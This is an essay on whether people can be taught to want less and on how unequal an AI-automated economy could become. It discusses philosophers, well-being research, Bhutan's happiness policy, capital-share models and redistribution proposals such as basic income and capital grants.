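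Scheidel's disasters also have little in common with the transfer from the owner to the workers. In Japan, war and inflation wiped out much of what the rich had owned, and ordinary people went hungry while the gap closed. Acemoglu and Robinson's argument suggests that the fear of violence can be enough to reduce inequality. Rulers in South Korea and Taiwan redistributed land after seeing what had happened to landowners in China. If these cases are typical, the rich in a very unequal society have little reason to share while it stays peaceful.

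## Whether people can be taught to want less

If the rich have little reason to share while a society stays peaceful, the other remedy, which Aristotle preferred, is to change what people want. This seems to require little money. The woman on $50,000 who says she needs $66,000 would have enough if her income rose by almost a third, or if someone persuaded her to lower her standard by a quarter.

### Limits in nature and limits in society

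The Greek philosopher Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, thought people became content by sorting their desires correctly. His *Letter to Menoeceus* divides desires into natural and vain ones. Some natural desires are necessary for happiness, for the body's ease or for life itself, and these are easy to satisfy. Hunger, for example, ends with a meal. A vain desire, such as the wish for a limitless fortune, rests on a false belief about what the fortune will do, which more money doesn't correct. So his advice for making a friend rich was to reduce the friend's desires. He didn't object to feasts, and thought people who normally lived on bread and water would enjoy them more and worry less about losing them.

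The Stoics told people to stop depending on anything outside their control. Epictetus, a former slave, put property and reputation in that category, and said that only our judgements and desires are up to us. A Stoic may prefer wealth but should never need it. Seneca recommended occasionally spending a few days eating the cheapest food and wearing the roughest clothes, to learn that poverty is bearable. He was also one of the richest men in Rome, and an enemy asked what kind of philosophy had earned him 300 million sesterces in four years at the emperor's side.

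Epicurus and the Stoics assumed that people can limit their own desires by thinking clearly. Durkheim disagreed in *Suicide* (1897). He argued that we stop eating when we are full, but nothing in the body or mind limits our desire for comfort in the same way. People with unlimited desires can never get closer to satisfying them and are bound to be unhappy. He thought society had to set the limit, through a rough public sense of how well a labourer, a clerk or an official may expect to live. This works only if people think the limit is just and think they have ended up in the right occupation. Abolishing inheritance wouldn't remove the need for a limit, because people also inherit talent, and the less gifted would still have to accept having less.

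Durkheim argued that sudden wealth upsets this arrangement. The old scale no longer fits and a new one takes time to form, so people's desires grow just when the rules are weakest. He called this condition anomie and thought it had become permanent in trade and industry as religion and the guilds lost influence.

His evidence was that suicides rise in booms as well as in crashes. In Italy they rose by 36 per cent between 1871 and 1877, while industry was expanding, and they were rare in poor places such as Ireland and Calabria. But some of the periods he treated as booms were not. He attributed a 90 per cent rise in Prussian suicides between 1875 and 1886 to German prosperity after unification, although the German stock market had crashed in 1873 and a long slump followed. In the United States between 1928 and 2007, suicide mostly rose in recessions and fell in expansions. The figures support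 his account of sudden losses much better than his account of sudden gains. His claim that people accept only limits they consider fair doesn't depend on suicide figures, and it fits the evidence that unfairness bothers people more than inequality.

In the Carnegie Council talk *How Much is Enough?* (2012), Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, and his son Edward, a philosopher, summarised their book's modern case for contentment. They agree with Durkheim that wants based on comparison have no natural end, and blame capitalism for inflaming them. By "enough" they mean enough for a good life, which consists of health, security, respect, friendship, leisure, harmony with nature, and what they call personality, the freedom to shape a life of one's own. They think these goods are recognisable in every culture. Edward doesn't want governments to aim at happiness itself, since a student on a double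 dose of Prozac may feel fine about failing his exams when he would be better off worrying.

The Skidelskys would shorten the working week, pay everyone a basic income, restrict advertising and tax what people spend at rates that rise with spending. This tax doesn't change how much anyone wants a bigger house, but it makes competing for one less expensive if everybody bids less. They also want to narrow inequality, because people need to be roughly equal to respect each other, and to spread property more widely, because owning some makes people independent. In their view, contentment requires redistribution, so a government couldn't use contentment as a cheaper substitute for it.

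### What training achieves

Psychologists study the opposite of contentment, which they call materialism. *Materialism and Living Well* (Kasser, 2018) defines it as the importance a person gives to money, possessions, image and status compared with other aims. By this definition, a person can become less materialistic by caring more about friends, without giving anything up.

Dittmar, Bond and colleagues (2014), in *The Relationship Between Materialism and Personal Well-Being*, combined 753 results from 259 groups of people. More materialistic people tended to have lower well-being. The correlation was −0.19 on the most widely used materialism scales and about −0.1 on measures of how much people cared about money alone. Wanting money seems to do less harm than believing that possessions show how well one is doing.

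The correlation between materialism and life satisfaction was about −0.13, weaker than for most other outcomes. If the link were causal, the Swedish figures suggest that making a person one standard deviation less materialistic would raise her life satisfaction about as much as a 30 to 45 per cent higher income. But unhappy people may also turn to possessions for comfort. Dittmar and colleagues found signs that unmet psychological needs, such as the need for close relationships, explain the link, and called for more experiments.

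Few researchers have tried to make people less materialistic, and their results are mixed. In *A Longitudinal Experimental Study Examining How and Whether Practicing Acts of Kindness Affects Materialism*, Drążkowski and Trepanowski (2022) randomly assigned 122 women to spend three weeks either doing kind acts or doing things related to their studies. Materialism fell and life satisfaction rose by about as much in both groups, so the kind acts may not have caused the changes. Kasser and colleagues had better results with a financial education programme, which reduced materialistic values and improved self-esteem over time, according to *Too Materialistic to Get Married and Have Children?*.

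There is much more evidence on gratitude exercises, such as writing down three good things that happened each day. The review *Mapping the evidence base of positive psychology interventions* gives an average gain in well-being of 0.31 to 0.38 SD. A larger 2025 analysis by Choi and colleagues, with studies from 28 countries, put it at about 0.19 SD. Estimates depend on what the comparison group does. An early review, summarised in *A Mobile App–Based Gratitude Intervention’s Effect on Mental Well-Being in University Students*, found that people who listed their blessings did better than people who listed their daily hassles but no better than other comparison groups, possibly because listing hassles makes people feel worse.

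Mindfulness training, which teaches people to pay calm attention to the present moment, has a similar record. In 2021, Galante and colleagues reviewed 136 trials conducted outside clinics. Mindfulness courses raised well-being by about 0.33 standard deviations compared with no training, but had no clear advantage over other activities meant to help, such as exercise.

Even a gain of 0.19 SD would be more than half of what doubling one's income adds to life satisfaction, and the exercise costs no more than a notebook. But people who write gratitude letters usually lose most of the gain within weeks unless they make a habit of it, although in one well-known trial people who noted three good things a day were still better off six months later. The participants were also mostly volunteers, and a national programme would have to reach people who think the exercise is silly.

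Most of these trials measured whether people felt better, not whether they wanted less. The psychologist Kirk Warren Brown and colleagues came closer to measuring wants in 2009, when they asked people how much money they had and how much they wanted. More mindful people reported a smaller gap between the two. Among people who took mindfulness training, the gap shrank most for those whose mindfulness increased most, though that doesn't show that the training caused the change.

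Even if training had a lasting effect, rising incomes among other people could undo it. Suppose that training teaches the woman on $50,000 to need exactly $50,000. If the incomes around her then double while hers stays the same, the formula for needed income puts her back at $66,000. The effect would hold if everyone got richer together, but she would need training again if the gap widened.

### Bhutan

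Happiness has been an official aim in Bhutan, a Buddhist kingdom, since the 1970s, when its king declared it more important than national output. Researchers there measure it with an index of 33 indicators, including health, schooling, prayer, community life and income. Each indicator has a level that counts as sufficient, and a person counts as happy if she reaches that level on at least 66 per cent of the weighted indicators. In 2022, 48.1 per cent of the population were happy by this measure, up from 40.9 per cent in 2010, according to the Centre for Bhutan and GNH Studies' *Launch of the 2022 GNH Index Results* (2023).

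Happiness on this index is only loosely related to income. In the richest fifth of the population, 41 per cent did not qualify as happy, while 29 per cent of the poorest fifth did. This is partly because the index is designed so that income above the sufficient level adds nothing to a person's score. The index also provides little evidence that Bhutanese people have learned to want less, because most of its improvement since 2015 came from better housing, incomes, schooling, services and literacy.

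Many people then left. Bhutan reopened its borders in 2022, and monthly departures through its international airport rose from fewer than 500 before the pandemic to more than 5,000 in early 2023. Tuoi Tre News' *Bhutan battles 'existential' population crisis with birth drive* (2026) reports that more than 71,000 Bhutanese were living abroad by May 2026, 39,000 of them in Australia. Fewer than 800,000 people live in Bhutan.

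Alaref, Etang Ndip and colleagues (2025), in *Migration Dynamics in Bhutan*, used a phone survey of 1,208 households to study who was leaving the country. Of the migrants, 53 per cent had university degrees, compared with 7 per cent of working-age people, and almost half had worked for the government. Most had earned less than 40,000 ngultrum a month in Bhutan, while most of those with jobs in Australia earned at least 60,000. But their occupational status fell. In Bhutan 46 per cent had been professionals, compared with 3 per cent in Australia, where six in ten worked in low-skilled cleaning or care jobs.

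The emigrants don't seem insatiable. On average they would return for less than they earned in Australia, and a fifth of those still planning to leave would stay for no more than the median wage of a skilled worker in Bhutan. Others wanted more than the country can pay, including the one migrant in five who wanted an income that only the top 1 per cent of Bhutanese earners receive. Many also left to study. It is therefore unfair to conclude that the happiness policy failed because people wanted too much. Incomes had grown quickly and far more people had degrees, but there were too few good jobs, and educated people could see what their skills would earn abroad.

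The Bhutanese government's response has been largely economic. It now pays families to have a third child. In September 2026 the prime minister, calling himself a salesman, asked the United Nations General Assembly for investors in Gelephu Mindfulness City, a new economic zone of about 2,600 square kilometres, according to Bhutan News Network's *From UN Sales Pitch to Reality* (2026).

### Wants that shrink to fit

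In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster discussed adaptive preferences, which people form by unconsciously fitting their wants to what they can get. His example was the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If a poor tenant doesn't want land because she has never had a chance of owning any, her contentment is not a reason to leave her without it. Elster thought Stoics who train themselves to want less were doing something different, because they change their desires on purpose, usually by coming to value what they have rather than by disparaging what they can't have.

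The economist Amartya Sen made a related objection to judging people's lives by their satisfaction. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although they were a particularly deprived group. Sen concluded that we should look at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat properly or read, as well as how they feel.

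Bhutan's researchers partly follow this advice by asking about schooling and housing, but a high score on some indicators can make up for a low one on others. Their example of a happy person is Karma Lhadon, an illiterate 70-year-old widow with a low income. Monkeys and wild boar often destroy her crops. She is healthy, devout and proud of her six children, and reaches the sufficient level on 71 per cent of the indicators. She may well be happy, but Sen would ask whether she could have learned to read if she had wanted to.

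Some adaptation is reasonable. If a pianist loses a hand and comes to love teaching, few people would want her to go back to longing for the concert stage. A fair test is whether people would keep their modest wants if they knew about the alternatives and could have them. The reopening of Bhutan's borders roughly tested this, at least for people who had degrees and could afford to fly out.

The American psychologist John Jost goes further than Elster and Sen. His theory of system justification, first proposed with Mahzarin Banaji in 1994, holds that people are motivated to see their society as fair because thinking otherwise is uncomfortable. In 2003 Jost and colleagues reported that disadvantaged Americans were sometimes the most supportive of the system. They reasoned that the people who suffer most from an arrangement have the greatest need to explain it to themselves.

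If that were generally true, the poor would help keep very unequal societies stable. But Mark Brandt tested it in 2013 with large American and international surveys covering about 150,000 people, and found no general tendency for disadvantaged people to trust or approve of the system more than others. Later comparisons between countries have often found that they trust or approve of it less. Some poor people do defend a system that harms them, and believing it is fair may make them feel better, but a government can't count on the poor to be its strongest supporters.

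### Who sets the limit

A nun who gives up her property knows what she is giving up and can usually leave the convent. Contentment chosen in this way should last even when people see that others are richer. But few people choose it, and the training trials give little reason to think that a course could make it common.

Communities can spread contentment more widely. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, wear plain clothes, limit their use of machines and live among much richer neighbours. Young people decide as adults whether to be baptised, and roughly 85 per cent stay. They show that a culture can hold down wants for generations inside a rich country, as Durkheim thought society must. The Amish do this partly by making it hard to leave. Their children finish school at about 14, and families may shun baptised members who break the rules.

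Rulers promote contentment for reasons of their own, and Bhutan is again an example. Its happiness index counts knowledge and practice of *driglam namzha*, the official code of etiquette. In 1989 the government imposed the code and the national dress on everyone, including the Nepali-speaking minority in the south, who had other customs. Protests followed in 1990, and more than 100,000 Nepali-speakers, about a sixth of the population, left or were driven out. Sha Bahadur Gurung, one of the protesters, died in prison in December 2025 after 35 years there (Bhutan News Network, *HRW Raises Alarm Over Death of Sha Bahadur Gurung*, 2026). Happiness surveys don't include people in exile or in Australia, so a country's average happiness can rise when its least contented people leave.

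Durkheim warned that when only custom and force restrain people's wants, society merely looks peaceful and discontent stays hidden. A government that preaches contentment while its own members get rich is relying on custom and force, and it will struggle to tell how many people believe what it preaches.

### A content majority and a restless minority

Even if many people are genuinely content with what they have, and freely chose to be, wealth inequality may grow because the people who aren't content are the ones who accumulate it.

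Imagine 100 households that each own $100,000, which earns 5 per cent a year. Ninety are content, so they spend their returns and leave the $100,000 alone. The other ten reinvest their returns and live on their wages.

| Years | Wealth of each content household | Wealth of each restless household | Share of all wealth held by the ten | Gini coefficient of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 10% | 0 |
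| 25 | $100,000 | $339,000 | 27% | 0.17 |
| 50 | $100,000 | $1.15 million | 56% | 0.46 |
| 100 | $100,000 | $13.2 million | 94% | 0.84 |

Nobody has cheated or lost anything, and if the content households don't compare themselves with the others, nobody complains. The society is stable in that it has no unrest and keeps its members' consent, but its wealth distribution never stops widening.

Teaching more people to be content doesn't fix this. If 99 households were content, the remaining one would own 57 per cent of the wealth after a century. That is less than the ten owned between them, but it would all belong to a single household. Power also tends to go to people who want it, because those who don't care to run companies or governments leave those jobs to those who do. In the 33-country survey, people who wanted as much money as possible also tended to value power.

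The argument depends on restless people being good at accumulating wealth, and many aren't. Materialistic people are more prone to compulsive buying, so a strong desire for wealth can leave someone in debt. Fortunes also pass to children, who may be content and spend them. And 5 per cent is a high return to sustain for a hundred years, particularly when there is more and more wealth to invest. These things slow the growth of inequality, but a few successful accumulators are enough to keep it growing, and contented people have no motive of their own to stop them.

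### Having enough

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt would ask what is wrong with the society in the table. In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) he argued that what matters morally is that everyone has enough, and that if they do, it doesn't matter if some have more. If ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive and there are only forty, all ten will die if it is shared equally, but giving five units each to eight of them could save those eight.

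Frankfurt thought a person has enough money if she is content with what she has, or could reasonably be, so that getting more isn't an important concern for her. She may still happily accept a raise, so people can have enough even if satisfaction never stops rising with income. He also thought that people who worry about equality harm themselves, because they measure their lives against what others have and lose sight of what they need.

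Frankfurt's critics reply that a person's needs often depend on what others have. The contented households can live well on $100,000 and their wages as long as the restless ones buy shares and machinery. If the restless ones buy up the land the others rent, or the newspapers and the politicians, $100,000 stops being enough, even though the contented households still have all of it. Frankfurt accepted that inequality can be bad for its effects and denied only that it is bad in itself. This leaves open how unequal wealth can become before those effects leave contented people without enough.

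## How unequal an automated economy could become

Every household in the example of the content and the restless had a wage to live on. In rich countries wages make up about 60 per cent of all income. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of land, buildings, machines and companies. If AI and robots could do all the work, the capital share could approach 100 per cent, and people without assets would have almost no income of their own.

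### Why machines have raised wages so far

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow until wars or heavy taxes interrupt it, because the rich save more and earn better returns. Many economists replied that the process corrects itself, because owners need workers to operate the capital they buy.

Imagine a town with 1,000 workers and 1,500 machines, where

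output = $200,000 × (workers × machines) / (workers + machines).

The town produces $120 million a year. If each worker and each machine earns what one more like it would add to output, a worker earns $72,000 and a machine earns its owner $32,000. If the owners then double the number of machines, output rises only to $150 million, because there are too few people to run them all. Firms compete for workers, so the wage rises to $112,500. Each machine now earns only $12,500, so the owners' total income falls by 22 per cent.

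No single owner can prevent this. Someone who buys one more machine raises her own income and slightly lowers everyone else's, but when all the owners do it, they all lose. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), compare them to people who own the oases in a desert and keep digging new ones until water is nearly worthless. (Philip Trammell is an economist and Dwarkesh Patel hosts a podcast.)

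How far returns fall depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines. In the town it is 0.5, so if wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 5 per cent more machines per worker. Accumulating capital shrinks capital's share of income if the elasticity is below 1 and raises it if the elasticity is above 1. Piketty thought it was above 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that the elasticity is not that high, at least in the United States. They conclude that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

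Robots that can do everything a person does would count as workers in the town's formula, so the owners could add workers as well as machines.

| The town has | Output | Wage | Owners' income | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, 1,500 machines | $120 million | $72,000 | $48 million | 60% |
| Twice the machines | $150 million | $112,500 | $37.5 million | 75% |
| Twice the machines and 1,000 robots | $240 million | $72,000 | $168 million | 30% |
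| Ten times the machines and 9,000 robots | $1.2 billion | $72,000 | $1.13 billion | 6% |

With robots, the owners can get richer indefinitely without raising anyone's wage, and the wage could also fall. If a robot cost no more to build than any other machine, owners would favour robots until both earned the same return, and the wage would settle at $50,000. In a more general model, Restrepo (2025) finds that wages end up at the cost of the computing power that could do the same work, and that labour's share of national income goes to zero. Even so, Trammell and Patel, whose argument is about shares, allow that pay might rise a great deal in absolute terms.

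### What a Gini coefficient of 0.95 would look like

Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and rich and poor owned the same mix of assets, the Gini for income would rise to about 0.75.

But rich and poor households own different kinds of assets. About half of what the poorer half of Americans own is real estate, mostly their own homes, which are of no use for building robots or running data centres. Company shares are much more useful to own in an automated economy, and the richest 1 per cent of American households hold 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half hold 1 per cent. The Gini coefficient of that distribution is at least about 0.9, and ownership of start-ups is even more concentrated.

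Trammell and Patel suggest an income Gini of 0.95 after full automation, as an illustration rather than an estimate. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

An economy with a Gini of 0.95 could have mass poverty or leave almost everyone well off, depending on how rich it is. Suppose that 99 per cent of people had equal incomes and the other 1 per cent had equal, higher ones. At a Gini of 0.95, the 99 per cent would share 4 per cent of all income, and each person at the top would have about 2,400 times as much as each of the others. If the economy were ten times as rich as today's, the 99 per cent would live on about 40 per cent of today's average income, and if it were a hundred times as rich, they would have four times today's average.

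### Patient savers and private returns

Inequality would stabilise at that level only if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same share of their income, earned the same return and had no sudden losses or gains. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to keep saving a larger share and earning higher returns, and the gap to keep widening.

Differences in saving matter much more when the return on wealth is high. Suppose a group with 1 per cent of all wealth reinvests everything it earns, while everyone else reinvests half. At a return of 5 per cent a year, the group owns about 10 per cent of all wealth after a century. At 20 per cent, it owns 98 per cent. Trammell and Patel think that returns in a fully automated economy would probably be many times higher than 5 per cent. In today's economy, so much saving would push returns down and wages up, which would slow the growth of the group's share.

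The rich may also get better returns because some investments are closed to everyone else. Companies are usually private while they are small and growing fast, so only founders, early employees and large investors gain from that growth. The share of American corporate capital in private companies has risen from 8 to 19 per cent since 2000. One reason is that more of a company's value now lies in technology it keeps secret, which small investors can't assess. AI might reverse this by making such companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool, but Trammell and Patel doubt that poorer people would ever get higher returns than the rich.

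Today new founders overtake old wealthy families, and heirs squander their inheritances. Once machines start and run the companies, Trammell and Patel argue, the profits will go to whoever owns the machines, and a family that spends its fortune will have no way to earn it back. Poor countries face a similar problem. They have grown faster than rich ones in recent decades by giving underused workers modern equipment, but this will stop working once their labor is no longer needed.

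As a remedy, Trammell and Patel propose a worldwide tax on capital, with rates that rise with wealth. It has to be global because owners can move their investments. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If she then puts all her new investment in the other country, she will have twice as much there after about a decade at a return of 5 per cent, but in less than a year at a return of 100 per cent. Land can't be moved, but all natural resources together earn only about 5 per cent of income, so a tax on them can't raise more than that.

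### Could labour's share really fall to zero?

The economist Brian Albrecht thinks Trammell and Patel jump from a rising capital share to one of 100 per cent. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he explains that a share of 100 per cent requires either that machines replace people perfectly in every task or that capital keeps growing faster than labour income for ever.

Capital keeps growing only while new machines earn enough to cover their loss of value and give savers the return they want. Rapid progress makes this harder, because each new generation of AI hardware makes the last one obsolete. If hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want another 3 per cent, a new machine must earn 33 per cent of its price each year, no matter how many machines already exist. In the town, where a machine earns $50,000 a year once owners have balanced robots and other machines,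 a new one is worth buying only if it costs less than about $150,000. If returns fall below the threshold, capital stops growing, perhaps with 70 or 80 per cent of income going to its owners.

The difference between a capital share of 80 per cent and one of 100 per cent matters for economic theory but less for inequality. If a tenth of the population owned all the capital and everyone else shared the wages equally, the income Gini would be 0.3 at a capital share of 40 per cent. At 80 per cent it would be 0.7, which is already higher than any on record.

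Albrecht also objects to the tax. In the standard model, savers insist on a certain return after tax and invest less until they get it, which leaves workers with fewer machines and lower wages. If savers in the town before it had robots insist on $32,000 per machine after tax, a 20 per cent tax means that each machine has to earn $40,000. The owners let their stock shrink to about 1,240 machines, which raises what each one earns, and the wage falls from $72,000 to $61,100. The tax raises about $9,900 per worker, so even if workers get all of it, they end up with $71,000, slightly less than without the tax.

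But the owners' income also falls, from $48 million to less than $40 million, so the gap narrows even though workers lose. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that redistribution can obviously reduce inequality, and that Albrecht seems to mean workers' living standards instead. Albrecht's objection is also about the transition. In the table's rows with robots, the wage no longer depends on the amount of capital, so a tax would slow growth without reducing pay.

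Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, but he doubts a more basic assumption, that people would still own the capital. If AI systems could hold property, they might invest better than any person and end up with most of it. Inequality among people could then be modest, because the largest fortunes would belong to AI systems.

### What only people can supply

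Other economists think that wages will hold up because people want some things specifically from other people. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, calls the work that provides these things the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and crafts. When farming became more productive, Americans did not spend the savings on more and more food, and farm work fell from about 40 per cent of jobs in 1900 to under 2 per cent. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects automated goods to become a similarly small part of spending.

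In an experiment by Imas and a colleague, people bid for art prints. Telling them that only one copy existed raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent, but that of an AI-generated one by only 21 per cent. People seem to assume that a machine could always make another. This is some evidence that human work has a value machines can't copy, although the maker matters more in art than in most purchases.

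Trammell has made the strongest version of this case himself, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for a research organisation. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods she consumes and L the amount of human services. Machines can give her up to 10 units of satisfaction and people at most 1, so she doesn't care much for human services. But L stays at 1, because there are only so many people, while K keeps growing. In proportion to what the last unit of each is worth to her, she spends 12 per cent of her budget on human services when K is 2. At K = 5 she spends 52 per cent, and at K = 10 almost 99 per cent. She has so many machine-made goods that another one is worth next to nothing.

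Trammell doubts that this will happen, mainly because people keep inventing new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, singers still receive a negligible share of spending, because people now buy new goods such as cars and phones. Concerts also take time, so if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people might skip a concert even if it were free. Other goods, such as natural beaches, could stay scarce too, and rival armies could absorb any amount of money.

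Inequality in an automated economy also depends on whether the owners' wants are insatiable. If rich people had enough machine-made goods, they would spend the rest of their money on other people's services, which would raise wages. In an interview with Patel, Trammell argued that people who never get enough of what capital can buy will save more than those who do, and will eventually own most of the wealth. The economy would then produce what they want, which may be more machines.

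Imas expects human services to remain a substantial part of rich economies, but accepts that labour's share of income may fall. Even if that share held up, a few star performers could earn most of it. The argument that human labour will stay scarce is therefore a good reason to doubt that capital will receive all income, but a weaker reason to expect ordinary people to keep up with owners of capital.

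### Growth that leaves workers no poorer

Workers can receive a smaller share of a larger economy without earning less. In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, Tabarrok (2026) starts with an economy that would grow by 2 per cent a year per person without AI, with workers receiving 60 per cent of the income. If AI raises growth to 5 per cent, the economy is 34 per cent larger after ten years than it would have been without AI, since 1.05^10 / 1.02^10 is 1.34. Labour's share can then fall to 60 / 1.34, or about 45 per cent, and workers as a group will still earn as much as they would have without AI. With growth of 10 per cent, it can fall to 28 per cent.

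Tabarrok's calculation leaves out the income of capital owners. Without AI, capital income is two-thirds of labour income (40 against 60). With AI, growth of 5 per cent and a labour share of 45 per cent, it is about 1.2 times labour income. Workers have lost nothing, but owners' income has nearly doubled relative to theirs.

The table shows this as income per person, assuming that a tenth of the population owns all the capital, that everyone else shares the wages equally, and that workers would earn $60,000 ten years from now without AI.

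| Growth over ten years | Labour's share | Each worker | Each owner | Owner's income as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | $60,000 | $360,000 | 6 |
| 5% | 45% | $60,000 | $663,000 | 11 |
| 10% | 28% | $60,000 | $1.38 million | 23 |

In practice, owners also work and many workers own some assets, so the gaps would be less clear-cut. The average also doesn't show individual losses. As Tabarrok acknowledges, a raise for nurses doesn't help a translator whose job disappears.

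How much redistribution AI requires depends on whether the aim is to protect workers' incomes or their share of total income. The first three columns of the next table show Tabarrok's scenarios, and the last shows what it would take to restore labour's 60 per cent share.

| Scenario | Growth and labour's share after ten years | Transfer that protects workers' income | Transfer that restores their share |
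|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces few tasks and adds little growth | 2.1%, 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP | 3.4% of GDP |
| AI also creates new work for people | 4.1%, 51.4% | none | 8.6% of GDP |
| AI displaces three-quarters of labour income | 10%, 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP | 37.1% of GDP |

In the last scenario, the government could protect workers' incomes with a transfer smaller than US payroll tax revenue, which is about 6 per cent of GDP. Restoring workers' share of income would cost seven times as much.

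Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find the same divergence in a different model, where some workers build AI, others lose out to it and the government taxes the first group to help the second. The tax rate needed to keep the second group at its old level of consumption rises at first and later falls, because a smaller part of a growing income is enough. The rate needed to maintain that group's share of the economy keeps rising as AI improves.

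Governments may let public benefits fall behind the rest of the economy without meaning to. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that if AI added half a percentage point a year to productivity growth across most of the US economy, federal debt after 30 years would be lower than the official projection by 39 per cent of GDP. Most of the improvement comes from spending that doesn't keep up with the economy. The pensions of people who have already retired, for example, rise only with prices, so part of the improvement would come from pensioners falling further behind everyone else.

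### Paying everyone the same amount

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the main proposals for sharing the gains. It argues that a universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, does not by itself reduce the spread of incomes.

In the earlier example, the owner gets $1 million a year and ten workers get $20,000 each. If each of the 11 people also gets $10,000 from an outside source, such as a newly found oil field, the owner is still $980,000 ahead of each worker. If everyone pays $10,000 in tax to fund the payment, no one's income changes. But if the owner alone pays for it, the payment works like the earlier transfer and cuts the gap to $870,000. The whole reduction comes from the tax, because the payment gives everyone the same amount.

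This is true only of gaps in dollars. With the oil money, the ratio of the owner's income to a worker's falls from 50 to about 34. Growiec and colleagues note that the Gini coefficient falls slightly, but with a payment as large as half a worker's income it falls further, from 0.74 to 0.68. For people who care about ratios, an equal payment does reduce inequality, even if nobody pays for it.

In a fully automated economy, a 30 per cent tax on all capital income, with the proceeds shared equally, narrows the dollar gap between any two people's incomes by 30 per cent, however much the economy grows. A payment fixed in dollars has less effect as the economy grows. If it starts at 30 per cent of average income and the economy grows by 10 per cent a year, it is worth less than 12 per cent of average income after ten years.

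Universal basic capital gives people a share of the assets instead of cash. It is the only one of these policies that also narrows the gap in ownership. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate their shares, or ownership would become concentrated again. The shares also need to include some of the new capital, because a stake handed out once shrinks as a fraction of all capital if its holders spend their dividends while the rich reinvest theirs.

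| Policy | Cost | Effect on income gaps | Effect on ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income fixed in dollars, paid for by taxing capital | A falling share of national income as the economy grows | Narrows them at first, then less and less | None |
| Basic income tied to capital income, paid for by taxing capital | A constant share of national income | Narrows them for as long as the tax lasts | None |
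| Capital grants | High at the start, lower later | Narrows them if the grants keep pace with new capital | Spreads it |

Capital grants are cheaper when returns are high. To give someone an income of $30,000 a year for ever, a government must grant her $600,000 of assets if they return 5 per cent a year, but only $150,000 if they return 20 per cent. However, Imas told Patel that grants would not help someone who loses her job within six months, and that nobody knows which companies' shares to hand out.

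How the government raises the money is a separate choice, as Trammell stressed in the same conversation. It could tax consumption and use the revenue to buy shares for everyone. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that rich countries rely mainly on taxes on labour income, which would shrink just as the need for redistribution grew. They see consumption taxes as the main replacement during the transition, because a constant rate doesn't discourage saving. Consumption taxes would fail later if AI systems used much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. Growiec and colleagues expect software to become abundant and income to flow to the chips and robots it runs on. If they are right, a tax on tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of AI models, would work for a while at best.

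Funding a basic income looks feasible. According to *An AI Capability Threshold for Funding a UBI*, AI would need to be only about five to seven times as productive as current automation for its profits to fund one, even if no new jobs appeared. If AI's capability doubled every year, it would reach that level around 2028, and if it doubled every ten years, around 2052. But even if the economy can easily afford a basic income, the gap between people living on it and the richest may still be very large.

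Taxing capital income to reduce inequality slows growth. Suppose that capital earns 10 per cent a year, that its owners reinvest whatever they have left after tax, and that the tax revenue goes to everyone else, who spend it. The economy grows by 9 per cent a year with a 10 per cent tax on capital income, and by 7 per cent with a 30 per cent tax. People without capital receive three times as much under the higher tax at first, but after about 60 years they would receive the same amount under either. The owners' after-tax income would by then be almost four times as high under the lower tax as under the higher one.

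## Whether a rich but very unequal society would be accepted

If machines did all the work, a government could pay everyone a comfortable income while the machines' owners stayed thousands of times richer. Trammell and Patel treat that gap as a problem. The technology analyst Ben Thompson replies to them in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, asking why it should matter who owns the robots if the robots give everyone every material thing they want.

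Thompson also doubts that such a world would arrive in this form, because it seems odd to him that AI could learn to do everything and still obey its human owners under 2025 property law. *On Owning Galaxies* makes the same objection to people who expect to trade their shares in AI companies for moons.

He grants that people judge their lives by comparison. When he was a boy in a small town in Wisconsin, his first flight gave him some status, because many of his friends had never flown. Now anyone can open Instagram and see strangers on private jets. He thinks technology has made people much richer but also made them feel worse off, by widening the group they compare themselves with.

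But if people still feel envy amid abundance, Thompson argues, they will also keep the rest of human nature, including the wish for human company. People will still want human lovers, and the courtship and status games around love will support an economy of their own. Nobody will impress a partner with a gift that robots can make for everyone. He expects AI art to make human art more valuable, and notes that in early 2026 OpenAI's video app, Sora, ranked below at least ten apps on which people post for each other. One app's ranking is weak evidence, since apps come and go. Like Imas, he points out that when farming declined, people found work that earlier generations could not have imagined.

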